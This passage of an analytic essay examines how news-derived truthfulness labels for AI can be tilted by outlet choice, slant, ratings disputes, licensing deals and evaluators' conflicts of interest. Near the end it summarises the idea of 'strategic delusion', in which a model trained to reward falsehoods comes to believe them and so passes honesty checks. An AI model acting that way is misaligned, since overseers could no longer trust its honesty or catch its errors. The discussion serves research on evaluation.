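A news archive could supply better material, because it often records competing accounts and the reasons they differ. For the Myanmar earthquake, a tester could give a model reports with the three death tolls of 3,770, 4,549 and 5,352. A full answer would attribute each count to its source and explain that the government's count covered only the areas it controlled. The verifier would need to check the attributions as well as the numbers. The average of the three counts is 4,557, eight more than the Democratic Voice of Burma's figure, so a verifier that allowed small numerical differences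 could accept the average even though nobody had reported it.

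## Does the choice of outlets tilt the labels?

An archive contains competing accounts only if its outlets reported them. The choice of outlets therefore affects which questions a test includes and what a model learns, even when every label is true.

### How true labels can tilt a test

The labels can tilt in three ways. Outlets decide which events to cover, and an event that none of them covers yields no label. Reporters choose which facts to report and how to word them, and researchers call a systematic tilt in those choices slant. The developer has only the outlets that agreed to a licence.

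Suppose Halvern has two newspapers. The Courier supports closing the Eastgate plant and writes mostly about its pollution. The Standard opposes the closure and writes mostly about jobs and electricity bills. Neither prints anything false. Model P correctly answers 90% of questions made from the Courier and 60% of those made from the Standard, and Model Q does the reverse. Their scores on a 100-question test depend entirely on the mix:

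| Questions from the Courier | Questions from the Standard | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 84% | 66% |
| 50 | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| 20 | 80 | 66% | 84% |

Someone who re-checked the labels against the original records would find nothing wrong with any of these tests. A model trained on the first mix would get four times as much training on pollution as on jobs and bills.

An outlet's wording can also affect how answers are graded. A question made from the Standard might ask how many jobs the closure will destroy, with 340 as the accepted answer. If a model replied that the plant employs 340 people, some of whom may find other work, its answer would be more accurate but could be marked wrong. Asking how many people work at the plant avoids the problem.

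Newspapers select true facts unevenly. Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2011), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, compared American papers that tended to endorse Democrats with papers that tended to endorse Republicans. When unemployment was high, the Democratic-leaning papers gave it relatively more coverage under a Republican president than under a Democratic one. Both groups had the same official unemployment figures. A developer who made labels from either group would get correct numbers, but probably too many from months when unemployment was high under the other party's president.

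### How researchers measure slant

*A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) counted how often members of Congress and 20 news outlets cited various think tanks and advocacy groups. It gave each outlet the political score of a politician with a similar pattern of citations. All but two outlets scored to the left of the average member of Congress. The main criticism is that reporters may cite a group for its expertise, whatever its politics. The method also gave some odd results, such as placing the American Civil Liberties Union slightly right of centre, largely because Republicans had quoted its objections to a campaign finance law.

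*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured newspapers' slant by their language. It identified phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats, and counted them in several hundred newspapers. Slant followed the politics of a newspaper's readers much more closely than those of its owner. But the index measures resemblance to a party's speech, which can reflect the subjects a newspaper covers as well as its attitude to them. The phrases also go out of date quickly. A newspaper whose language falls midway between the parties isn't necessarily neutral, since the parties may not be equally far from the facts.

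More recent methods have people or language models judge the text. NewsBench's experts, for example, used one flowchart to decide whether a chatbot's answer favoured one side and a second to decide which. Agreement on the direction was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65). The full flowcharts are proprietary, and the second covers only the American left and right. Wilde and colleagues concede that "reasonable people can disagree about where the lines fall".

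None of these methods checks whether a statement is true, so a developer has to measure factual error separately. Re-checking labels corrects errors but doesn't remove a tilt. Adding questions from other outlets can correct the tilt, though it may introduce new errors. Dropping a partisan newspaper might remove many accurate labels about subjects that its rivals ignore.

NewsBench's results for chatbots show how far accuracy and neutrality can diverge, which a single quality score would hide. GPT-5.5 had by far the lowest rate of false claims, but a quarter of its answers failed the neutrality test. Among the failures with a clear direction, those that leaned left outnumbered those that leaned right by 15.5 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro made false claims more than three times as often, but fewer of its answers (17%) failed the neutrality test, and its left-to-right ratio was 4.9 to 1.

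### Ratings of whole outlets

Developers can use ratings of outlets instead of measuring slant and error themselves. NewsGuard awards up to 100 points on nine criteria. An outlet earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content, and a total of 25 for meeting four criteria about disclosure, such as naming owners and labelling adverts. An outlet that failed only the criterion on false content would still score 78, so the score is a poor estimate of the share of claims that are wrong.

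Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller American site, rates outlets' factuality and politics separately. For the political rating, it defines a left-wing and a right-wing position in each of 16 policy areas, including abortion, taxes and voter ID. These definitions suit American outlets better than, say, Indian ones. Ad Fontes Media assigns individual articles to panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst, and averages their scores.

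*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 websites and found that they generally correlated highly. This suggests that the ratings don't depend much on any one rater's judgment, though the raters could still share a bias. The comparison also included many sites that no developer would license. Raters can easily agree that a national newspaper is more reliable than a hoax site, but they probably agree less about established newspapers, where a developer most needs the ratings.

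*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several older models could reproduce such ratings. It gave each model an outlet's name and asked for the outlet's factuality (low, mixed or high) and politics (left, centre or right). The table shows how often the models' answers matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

| Predictor | Factuality | Politics |
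|---|---|---|
| Most common rating every time | 57.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.5% | 87.4% |

The best model correctly identified most outlets' political leanings but did no better on factuality than a program that always answered "high". GPT-3.5 rated too many outlets "low", and Media Bias/Fact Check gave about three-quarters of those outlets a higher rating.

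Mujahid and colleagues got much better results by asking GPT-3.5 a set of 18 questions about each outlet, such as whether it was pro-Trump, and training a simple classifier on the replies. The classifier matched 80.6% of the factuality ratings, but it had learned from the site's ratings of other outlets, so this is no evidence that the ratings are right. Its errors also favoured popular and American outlets. In another test, by Yang and Menczer (2025), which they cite, ChatGPT's credibility scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with experts' scores.

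Some researchers already use outlet ratings as ground truth for individual statements. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to score text from 0.1 to 1. They gave each statement a base score from its source:

**base score = 0.4 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes + 0.25 × NewsGuard**

Most sources scored above 0.8, so the researchers created less reliable examples by damaging the text and multiplying the base score by a factor for each kind of damage. Reversing a statement's meaning, such as by changing "is" to "is not", had a factor of 0.4. A reversed statement from an outlet with a perfect score would thus get 0.4, more than the 0.3 given to an intact, true statement from an outlet with a score of 0.3. The formula would also give a high score to a false story from a highly rated outlet, such as News.com.au's report of Chinese planes flying to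 Iran.

Outlet ratings are more useful for deciding which outlets' labels to check most often. An individual label needs evidence about its own claim.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

A developer who relies on ratings may also be drawn into a political dispute. Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to decide where their adverts appear, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, has objected to this. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* covers the dispute up to April 2026. In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, accused NewsGuard of having "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He also said it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records on its ratings, methods and communications.

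NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages in response to its probe, then sued the agency in February 2026. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026), NewsGuard accuses the FTC of using its powers "to attack and punish a private news organization". NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores.

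The FTC denies retaliating. It says that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard has misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*). It argues that large advertising agencies broke competition law by agreeing on common "brand safety" standards. It also claims that the agencies used data from NewsGuard and others that classed conservative-leaning sites as "misinformation" (EMARKETER, *FTC settles with Publicis, WPP, and Dentsu*).

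The FTC now has orders against all six of the biggest ad agencies. The April settlements with three of them bar the agencies from steering money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks. That month, the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlements had made the records unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made matters worse because they kept agencies from using its service.

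A judge denied NewsGuard an injunction because, according to its lawyer, the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the FTC restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden on it (MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). In early October 2026 the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the company had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). They have apparently not yet ruled.

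The ruling will concern free speech and the limits of the FTC's powers, so it is unlikely to show whether the ratings are fair. A lower average score for conservative sites wouldn't show this either, because it could result from biased raters or from more errors on those sites. A better test would have people check claims from rated outlets without knowing which outlet published them. If conservative outlets had lower ratings than left-leaning ones with the same error rate, that would support Ferguson's claim of bias.

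### Does training for truthfulness shift a model's politics?

Even labels with no political content may affect a model's politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examines reward models, which score text so that another model can learn from the scores. The researchers trained three sizes of an open model, Pythia, to score true statements higher than false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by AI. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, each pair on a single topic.

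In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on people's general preferences, also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues looked for the cause. They had already removed political material, which made up at most about 2% of any dataset, before training. They also trained a very simple model that could learn only short word sequences, to see whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style. A shared style might explain the result for the AI-written facts, but not for the other three datasets.

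A popular explanation would be that the facts favour the left. The results by topic don't fit it well. Adding the regression's overall effect to its effect for each topic gives the following gaps, on the models' own scale:

| Topic | Side with the higher reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left | 0.23 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

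If science questions had taught the models which side was right, one would expect a large gap on climate change and little effect on unions or the death penalty, where much of the dispute is about values. The models may have picked up associations in pretraining that the new training strengthened. The study is also limited because its models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it measured reward models' preferences rather than a chatbot's answers.

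Later tests show that finished chatbots often lean left, but they don't show why. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between +19 and +39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that its rightward lean could be due to chance. On NewsBench, Grok 4.3's failures with a political lean favored the right over the left by 4.2 to 1, while those of the three other models leaned left.

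Neither test separates the effect of truthfulness training from the effects of everything else developers do, and none of Fulay and colleagues' datasets consisted of news. A developer could test the effect of outlet choice by training copies of one model on labels from different groups of outlets and giving each copy the same paired statements.

### Are established outlets the best available standard?

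People who favour established outlets usually cite the outlets' working methods. Wilde and colleagues built NewsBench on editorial standards, which they describe as "shared criteria that determine how evidence is sourced, how claims are verified". Established publishers also name their reporters, publish some corrections and can be sued for libel. This argument requires only that newspapers be more reliable than anything else that covers as many events, not that they be neutral or free of error.

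Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, rejects established news outlets as a standard. In June 2025 a reply from Grok described right-wing political violence since 2016 as more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called this "objectively false" and wrote, "Grok is parroting legacy media". Days later he said xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", then train on the result. Brendan Carr, who chairs the US Federal Communications Commission, has called the news-rating company NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel".

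Sceptics can cite a 2022 survey by researchers at Syracuse University, in which 36% of American journalists called themselves Democrats and only 3.4% Republicans, though about half said they were independents. Professional standards also control the accuracy of sentences better than they control which stories get covered. However, journalists' politics need not determine their coverage. Hassell, Holbein and Miles (2020) emailed political journalists about a fictitious candidate for a state legislature, varying the candidate's ideology, and found no bias against conservatives in who got a reply. That is good evidence about which candidates journalists respond to, but weak evidence about how they word a story.

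Musk's alternative, a model that rewrites human knowledge, also needs a standard for deciding what counts as an error. If that standard is the model's own judgment, a test based on the result measures agreement with Grok. On NewsBench, Grok made false claims about four times as often as GPT-5.5, although slightly less often than Claude, so its record gives no strong reason to prefer its judgment as the standard. A sceptic could fairly object that journalists helped to write NewsBench's standards. Court records, votes and original data offer a better way to compare the two approaches, because neither side produced them.

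US rules on "truth-seeking" AI don't set a standard for judging truth. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register (2025), requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to write these principles into contracts. Agencies may ask sellers for the results of bias tests and for information about anything done in training that affects factuality. The memo doesn't name a source to check truth against, so a seller could comply with or without labels from newspapers.

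In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy for the wider market under which a company that distorts a model's output for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving consumers. Ferguson asked the public for examples of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The digital rights group EFF (2026) responded that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the agency an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". A developer who trained on labels from mostly left-leaning outlets might be accused of such deception even if every label were true, so measuring the tilt beforehand would help.

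### Testing for tilt

The simplest test is to remove one outlet's labels and rescore the models. If the outlet supplies a share w of the labels, and a model's agreement rate is A on the whole test and Aⱼ on that outlet's labels, the score changes by

**w(A − Aⱼ)/(1 − w)**

Suppose an outlet supplies 5% of the labels and a model scores 10 points lower on them than on the whole test. Removing that outlet raises the model's score by about half a point. But if ten such outlets share a political leaning, they supply half the labels, and removing them all raises the score by 10 points. A developer therefore needs to check the effect of removing outlets by political group as well as one at a time. Grouping them requires political ratings, so it is sensible to repeat the check with ratings from a second organisation.

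Removing any labels changes a score a little. The developer can measure how much by repeatedly removing as many labels at random as the outlet supplied. If removing the outlet's own labels changes the score more than that, it still doesn't prove slant, because questions drawn from a financial newspaper, for example, may be harder. Changes in the ranking of models are more informative, especially if they persist when the developer compares only questions on the same subject. In the Halvern test with 80 questions from the Courier, removing that paper's questions lowers Model P from 84% to 60% and raises Model Q from 66% to 90%, which reverses their ranking. The developer then has to read the questions to find out why.

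Comparing languages can reveal a tilt that all the outlets in one country share. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. It tried five ways to change a model's stance, and switching the language of the prompt worked best. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side. A developer could put the same questions to a model in several languages and score the answers separately against labels from each region's outlets. Using the same questions matters because different stories can also change the scores. The BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues covered six languages, but each service had its own stories, so a difference in scores could reflect the stories instead of the language.

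Rules about reliability can also create a regional tilt. NewsBench's source standard flags Al Jazeera, but not the BBC, as state-controlled because it considers the BBC publicly funded but editorially independent. Experts' agreement on the flag was only 0.69 in the final test, though many people would accept that distinction. A developer who dropped every flagged outlet would lose a large source of reporting on the Middle East.

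Removing outlets and rescoring will not reveal an event that none of the licensed outlets covered. To find such events, the developer needs a list from outside the news, such as court dockets or the USGS's earthquake catalogue, and can then check which entries have no labels.

### Outlets that refuse or sue

The gaps differ between developers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 but licensed its journalism to Amazon, and CNN sued Perplexity but supplies Apple. Two companies could follow the same procedure and end up with different tests because of their legal disputes.

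A missing outlet may matter little for widely reported facts, because other outlets usually publish them too. It matters more for investigations and local stories that only one newsroom has reported.

Whether the gaps tilt the labels depends on which outlets are missing. If refusals had nothing to do with politics, region or size, they would mainly make the test smaller. But a small paper may lack the lawyers to negotiate a licence, and a large one may hold out for a better price or a court ruling. To estimate the effect, a developer could have people write questions by hand from a few hundred of the missing outlets' articles, then compare the models' scores on those questions with their scores on the main test. With 500 such questions and a score of about 90%, the margin of error would be roughly 2.6 points, so the comparison could detect a large tilt but not a small one.

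## Who gains from how the labels come out?

Lawsuits and licences affect which outlets are missing from a test, and they also give publishers a stake in the answers to some of its questions. The New York Times has sued Perplexity as well as OpenAI, and in October 2026 it joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants better terms from AI companies, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. If Amazon used its licence to make labels from the newspaper's coverage of AI, some of those labels would concern companies the newspaper has sued.

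### Interests on both sides

Someone who supplies or judges an answer has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from it, even if they are honest. The table pairs each interest with a question whose answer that interest could influence.

| Interest | Question it could affect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher sells the labels | What share of newspaper stories contain errors? | Possible: a low figure would make archives more valuable |
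| Publisher is the subject | Did Der Spiegel print invented interviews? | Possible |
| Publisher judges the answers | Did a chatbot misrepresent Radio France? | Documented in the EBU's study |
| Publisher competes for readers | Are chatbots a reliable way to get news? | Documented in the same study |
| Publisher is suing | Did OpenAI infringe the Times's copyright? | Lawsuit documented, effect on labels only possible |
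| Developer wants to please a partner | Which outlet broke the story? | Possible: ChatGPT cites some partners unusually often |
| Developer wants to justify its spending | Do licensed articles make answers more accurate? | Developers make this claim without publishing measurements |
| Developer wants to limit legal risk | Can its chatbot reproduce paywalled articles? | Possible |
| Developer wants better coverage | Has the company kept its safety promises? | Alleged |

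The documented cases show that some parties have an interest in how the labels come out, but they don't show that anyone changed a label because of it. The allegation about coverage comes from people such as Jeff Jarvis, a journalism scholar who called developers' payments to publishers "pure lobbying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds Washington Post content to ChatGPT*. The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the likely value of its own owner's deal with OpenAI is some evidence against that allegation.

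Sometimes the buyer and the seller of journalism want the same label. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) described the agreement as "using vetted journalism to bolster the accuracy of ChatGPT's responses". A label based on that sentence would treat the improved accuracy as fact, though neither company had shown it.

Most of these interests affect few labels. If 100 labels in a test of 10,000 concerned AI companies or the licensor, and all 100 were wrong, a model's score would change by at most one percentage point. The model could still learn those false answers in training. A judge who is too harsh or too lenient, however, can affect the marks on all 10,000 answers.

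### Broadcasters as judges

In the EBU's 2025 study, public broadcasters judged products that compete with them for audiences. In the foreword, BBC and EBU executives warn that AI answers may be drawing people away from trusted sources. They ask developers for clearer links and more control for publishers, and ask regulators to consider the prominence of public broadcasters' content. The broadcasters also have reason to care about errors, since 42% of adults in BBC research cited by the EBU said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

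Each broadcaster began its prompts with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible" to see how chatbots treated its reporting. Its own journalists then rated the answers, and 271 journalists took part across the study. A project team at each organisation checked the significant issues the journalists had flagged, and a central team made a further check, but each organisation remained responsible for the quality of its own data.

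Leaving aside misquotation, the journalists found significant inaccuracies in 464 of the 2,709 answers. In 288 of these, they said the chatbot had inaccurately reproduced their own organisation's content. A journalist who treats a colleague's article as correct might penalise a chatbot for contradicting a mistake in it. Even if all 288 answers were accurate, 6.5% of the 2,709 answers would still contain a significant inaccuracy.

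The central team hid the assistants' names from the journalists, which made it harder to punish a particular company. The BBC's results suggest that either this worked or its journalists didn't try to punish anyone. The BBC threatened to sue Perplexity in June 2025, around the time the broadcasters were collecting answers. But its journalists found significant issues in about a third of Perplexity's answers, a similar share to ChatGPT and Copilot and a smaller one than Gemini.

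Other parts of the design favoured the chatbots. The broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI crawlers for the test and chose questions from real audience searches without regard to difficulty. The project teams focused their checks on issues that journalists had flagged as significant, so they were more likely to remove false alarms than to find errors the journalists had missed.

The journalists may still have been too strict with chatbots in general. They knew that an AI had written every answer, and the central team came from two organisations with the same interest. Mixing in answers written by human journalists in the same format would have shown whether the raters were equally strict with people.

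In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) from the University of Zurich put 48 specific news questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity several times in German and French. As outside judges, they judged more than 90% of the answers mostly or fully correct. The broadcasters' journalists had found significant inaccuracies in 20% of ChatGPT's answers and 16% of Perplexity's.

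The gap doesn't show that the broadcasters were biased. Some of the Swiss questions asked only whether a statement was true, and the researchers did not check whether the chatbots had represented their sources correctly. In a fairer comparison, outsiders would rate a random sample of the answers the broadcasters rated. With 300 answers, the margin of error on the 45% figure would be just under six percentage points.

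### Campaigns before and after the study

On 5 May 2025, 19 days before the broadcasters began generating these answers, the EBU (2025) and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, launched a campaign called News Integrity in the Age of AI. They demanded that developers use news only with the originator's authorisation, and that the original source be "apparent and accessible", according to The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025). The BBC had already published its first, worse results in February, so the timing is less suspicious than it sounds.

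The EBU, WAN-IFRA and the magazine association FIPP used the study's findings to promote another campaign. FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* invites news organisations to endorse the campaign in the hope that AI companies will "address the problem urgently". In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability at an event alongside a UN meeting on AI. Advanced Television's report of the event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), repeated the 45% figure more than a year after the chatbots had given the answers.

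DW's coverage of the EBU research shows how an interested party's journalism could produce a bad label. The research found at least one significant issue of any kind, including a missing source, in 45% of answers. DW, Germany's international broadcaster and a participant in the research, misreported this as assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". A developer who used DW's sentence as a label would reward models for exaggerating chatbots' failings. DW's statement on the research also called for regulation and for creators to get "a fair share in the returns" from their content. The error may only be loose wording, but it favours DW's side of the argument.

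### Do chatbots cite paying partners more often?

In an early check of ChatGPT's search results, Poynter (2024) found that only 32 of the first 100 links came from sources without an OpenAI deal. One journalist ran the searches, and the media researcher Felix Simon advised Poynter to treat such evidence with caution.

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a much larger study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues in Hamburg, compared five weeks of answers from ChatGPT's web interface and its API, which other software uses to access the model. The Decoder reports the following results from more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. OpenAI's partner Axel Springer owns Welt and Bild.

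| | Web interface | API |
|---|---|---|
| Welt and Bild, share of references | about 13% | 2% |
| Public broadcasters, share of sources | 34.6% | 12.2% |
| Welt's rank among sources | 1st | 61st |
| Bild's rank among sources | 5th | 158th |

The web interface cited more established journalism of every kind than the API did, so a licence can't fully explain the Axel Springer titles' larger share there. The public broadcasters' share was 2.8 times as high in the web interface as in the API. If the Axel Springer titles' share had risen by the same factor, it would have been about 6%, not 13%. The rest of the increase may come from the licence, but OpenAI does not explain how the two channels differ.

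In another German study, the think tank Agora asked five assistants for current news and their sources, according to *The new gatekeepers*, a summary by the PR agency Fink & Fuchs. ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined, while each of the other four assistants cited a public broadcaster most. The agency's citation counts for the five assistants don't add up to its total, so the exact numbers are doubtful. The pattern does fit the Hamburg result, but it could reflect access more than favouritism, since OpenAI's deal covers paid articles that other assistants may be unable to read.

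British evidence is more mixed. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in late 2025. ChatGPT used The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). But The Guardian was also Gemini's top source, with 37% of Gemini's links to publishers compared with 27% of ChatGPT's, according to *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026). Neither account mentions a deal between The Guardian and Google. The Sun's owner, News Corp, is also an OpenAI partner, yet ChatGPT used The Sun in only 1% of answers.

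Blocked crawlers explain part of the pattern. The BBC tries to block AI companies' crawlers, and OpenAI is quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* as saying it respects this choice. The block also removes The Guardian's biggest rival from ChatGPT's sources. Publishers can also refuse Gemini, and the BBC was missing there too. At the time, they could not refuse Google's AI Overviews without affecting their place in search results, and the BBC was the top source in AI Overviews. It was also the top source on Perplexity, despite blocking that company's crawlers. Perplexity said it respected such blocks but had used other companies' crawlers, and that it had since changed its agreements with them.

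IPPR has its own policy position, as it recommends collective licensing and public money for a BBC-led AI news service. Its sample is small, and Claude wrote the queries. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, used the same data to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the outlets' shares. Nielsen found that AI tools concentrate attention on fewer outlets than other routes to news do. That supports IPPR's finding of a narrow range of outlets, but it doesn't show why particular outlets come first.

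A better test of the effect of payment would count citations of an outlet for some months before and after its licence begins, and compare the change with the change at similar outlets without a deal. Researchers could repeat the test when a contract ends.

A label can be correct even if its source is cited often, but frequent citation becomes a problem if a developer treats a link to a partner as a sign of a good answer, or uses a chatbot with search to check labels made from the partner's articles. In the second case, the chatbot might confirm a label with the article it came from.

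### What the contracts promise publishers

The published terms mostly concern display and credit. The Axel Springer deal includes attribution and links to full articles, according to ChatGPT's summary of the announcement (*OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*), which a user posted on OpenAI's forum. The Guardian's deal provides for credit beside short summaries and extracts, and The Washington Post's provides for direct citations. These accounts mention no minimum accuracy, penalty for misrepresentation or right for the publisher to approve labels, though the full contracts may contain such terms.

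AI tools may credit publishers incorrectly even when developers have promised them credit. Columbia University's Tow Center asked eight AI search tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of news articles, and the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. They often failed even where developers had formal agreements with the publishers, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*.

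Developers could make their chatbots name news sources more often by changing how they write answers. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four models with web search on 140 Canadian articles. The models named a Canadian source in the text of only 28% of answers, but the rate rose to between 74% and 97% when they were directly asked for the outlet. A contract could therefore reasonably require a chatbot to name its sources.

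A clause on accuracy would need careful wording. If it required only that the chatbot represent the partner's articles correctly, the chatbot would be rewarded for matching articles that may be wrong. A clause that protected the partner's brand could do more harm. If Der Spiegel's contract had one, a developer might hesitate to reward the correct answer about the magazine's invented interviews. No published contract term gives a partner's brand that kind of protection.

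Partners also have informal influence. When OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT, it said it had "carefully listened to feedback" from publishers with licences, according to CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024). Such feedback helps everyone when it concerns broken links, but would mainly help the partner if it concerned which outlet should appear first.

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) wants publishers to agree on the terms they seek. The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched it in February 2026, and the AP later joined as a founding member. SPUR aims for shared technical standards, a licensing framework and fair payment, but members remain free to make their own deals, as the Reuters Institute explains. The published accounts of its aims do not include control over how developers score answers. Press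 Gazette, a main source of public information about AI deals, is now an associate member, which it disclosed in Tobitt's article on the coalition.

### Evaluators and fact-checkers

Organisations outside publishing also have a stake in how the labels come out. NewsGuard sells AI developers data on false claims, so an audit in which chatbots repeat many falsehoods also advertises its product. Forum AI needs developers to trust its automated judges, and its launch post gave a higher rate of agreement with experts than its paper did for factuality. Customers should rely on the result for the task they care about, though the difference doesn't prove an intent to mislead.

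Fact-checkers often depend on a few large funders. Meta paid PolitiFact and others for years to check posts on its platforms, then ended the programme in the United States in 2025. A fact-checker might hesitate to publish a harsh verdict on Meta AI while Meta is paying it, or might judge Meta AI more harshly after the payments end. Google has funded Full Fact in the past, yet Full Fact published a list of errors by Gemini models. That case is reassuring, but it doesn't show what other fact-checkers have chosen not to test.

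Evaluators should disclose who pays them, including developers whose products they don't test. They should also publish how they chose the questions, because an evaluator can mark every answer correctly and still favour a customer by leaving out subjects on which the customer's model does badly.

### Could someone capture the judges?

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues foresaw a larger version of this problem. The team, mostly Oxford researchers with one from OpenAI, proposed truthfulness standards for AI and two kinds of institution to apply them. Adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would assess whole systems.

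They then raised the main objection to their own proposal. Nobody knows everything that is true, so any judge will make mistakes. If one judge becomes the official arbiter, political interests may take it over for propaganda or censorship. Even if they don't, its old verdicts could become doctrine that is hard to revise when new evidence appears.

News archives are especially prone to the second danger because they consist of past accounts. Suppose thousands of labels repeat an early explanation of an accident, and investigators later reject it. The developer has to pay to find and replace those labels, and the publisher may be reluctant to admit that its reporting was wrong. The false account can therefore survive even if neither has a political aim.

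Evans and colleagues reply that a standard should target only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A chatbot that repeated the AP's false report of the journalist Volodymyr Volodovyuk's death would probably not have been negligent before the correction, but a chatbot with access to the correction would have been. Under this standard, no single article determines whether a statement was a negligent falsehood, which limits a licensor's power. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be free to propose unconventional theories, and they don't want adjudicators to depend heavily on precedent.

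Even under a narrow standard, a judge that serves its sponsors' interests can choose which claims to check. It could rule correctly on every falsehood that hurts its sponsors and never check one that helps them.

Another reply is that without outside tests, developers judge whether their own models are truthful, and their interest in the result is at least as strong as a publisher's. The danger of capture depends more on how many archives and evaluators there are than on whether outside tests exist. If several compete, a developer can notice when one gives unusual results. But if a government required every model to pass a test based on one archive, control of that archive would be extremely valuable. Current US rules on truthful AI don't name any such source.

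Evans and colleagues also explain why checking a model's honesty would not expose a captured judge. They define an honest model as one that says only what it believes. If training rewards a false statement, such a model has an incentive to come to believe it, which they call "strategic delusion". It would then pass the honesty check while repeating the judge's error, so someone has to check the statement against the facts.

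### Safeguards and their limits

Blind rating takes little effort, and it should hide whether a person or an AI wrote each answer and which outlet supplied the label, as well as the assistants' names. But an answer sometimes includes an outlet's name, as in "according to the BBC". One group of raters could check the facts with those names removed, while another checks only whether the attributions are right.

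Recusal means nobody supplies or judges answers about themselves, their partners or their opponents in court. Dropping 100 such labels from a test of 10,000 shrinks it by only 1%. If those subjects are important to the test, the developer can instead make the labels from court rulings or from outlets without a stake.

The broadcasters could have exchanged answers for rating, so that no journalist judged how chatbots had treated their own newsroom. Of the 23 sets of ratings, 14 shared a language with at least one other set: four were in English, three each in French and German, and two each in Dutch and Swedish. The other nine would have needed outside raters. Exchanging answers would not have removed a dislike of chatbots shared across the industry.

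Several licensors can check one another only if they don't share owners, agency copy or an interest in how the label comes out. The AP, the BBC, the Financial Times and The New York Times are separate newsrooms, so if one publishes a false death toll, another might well have the right one. But all four belong to the same coalition on whether developers should pay for training data, so licensing articles from a fifth member would give a developer more labels but no independent view on that question.

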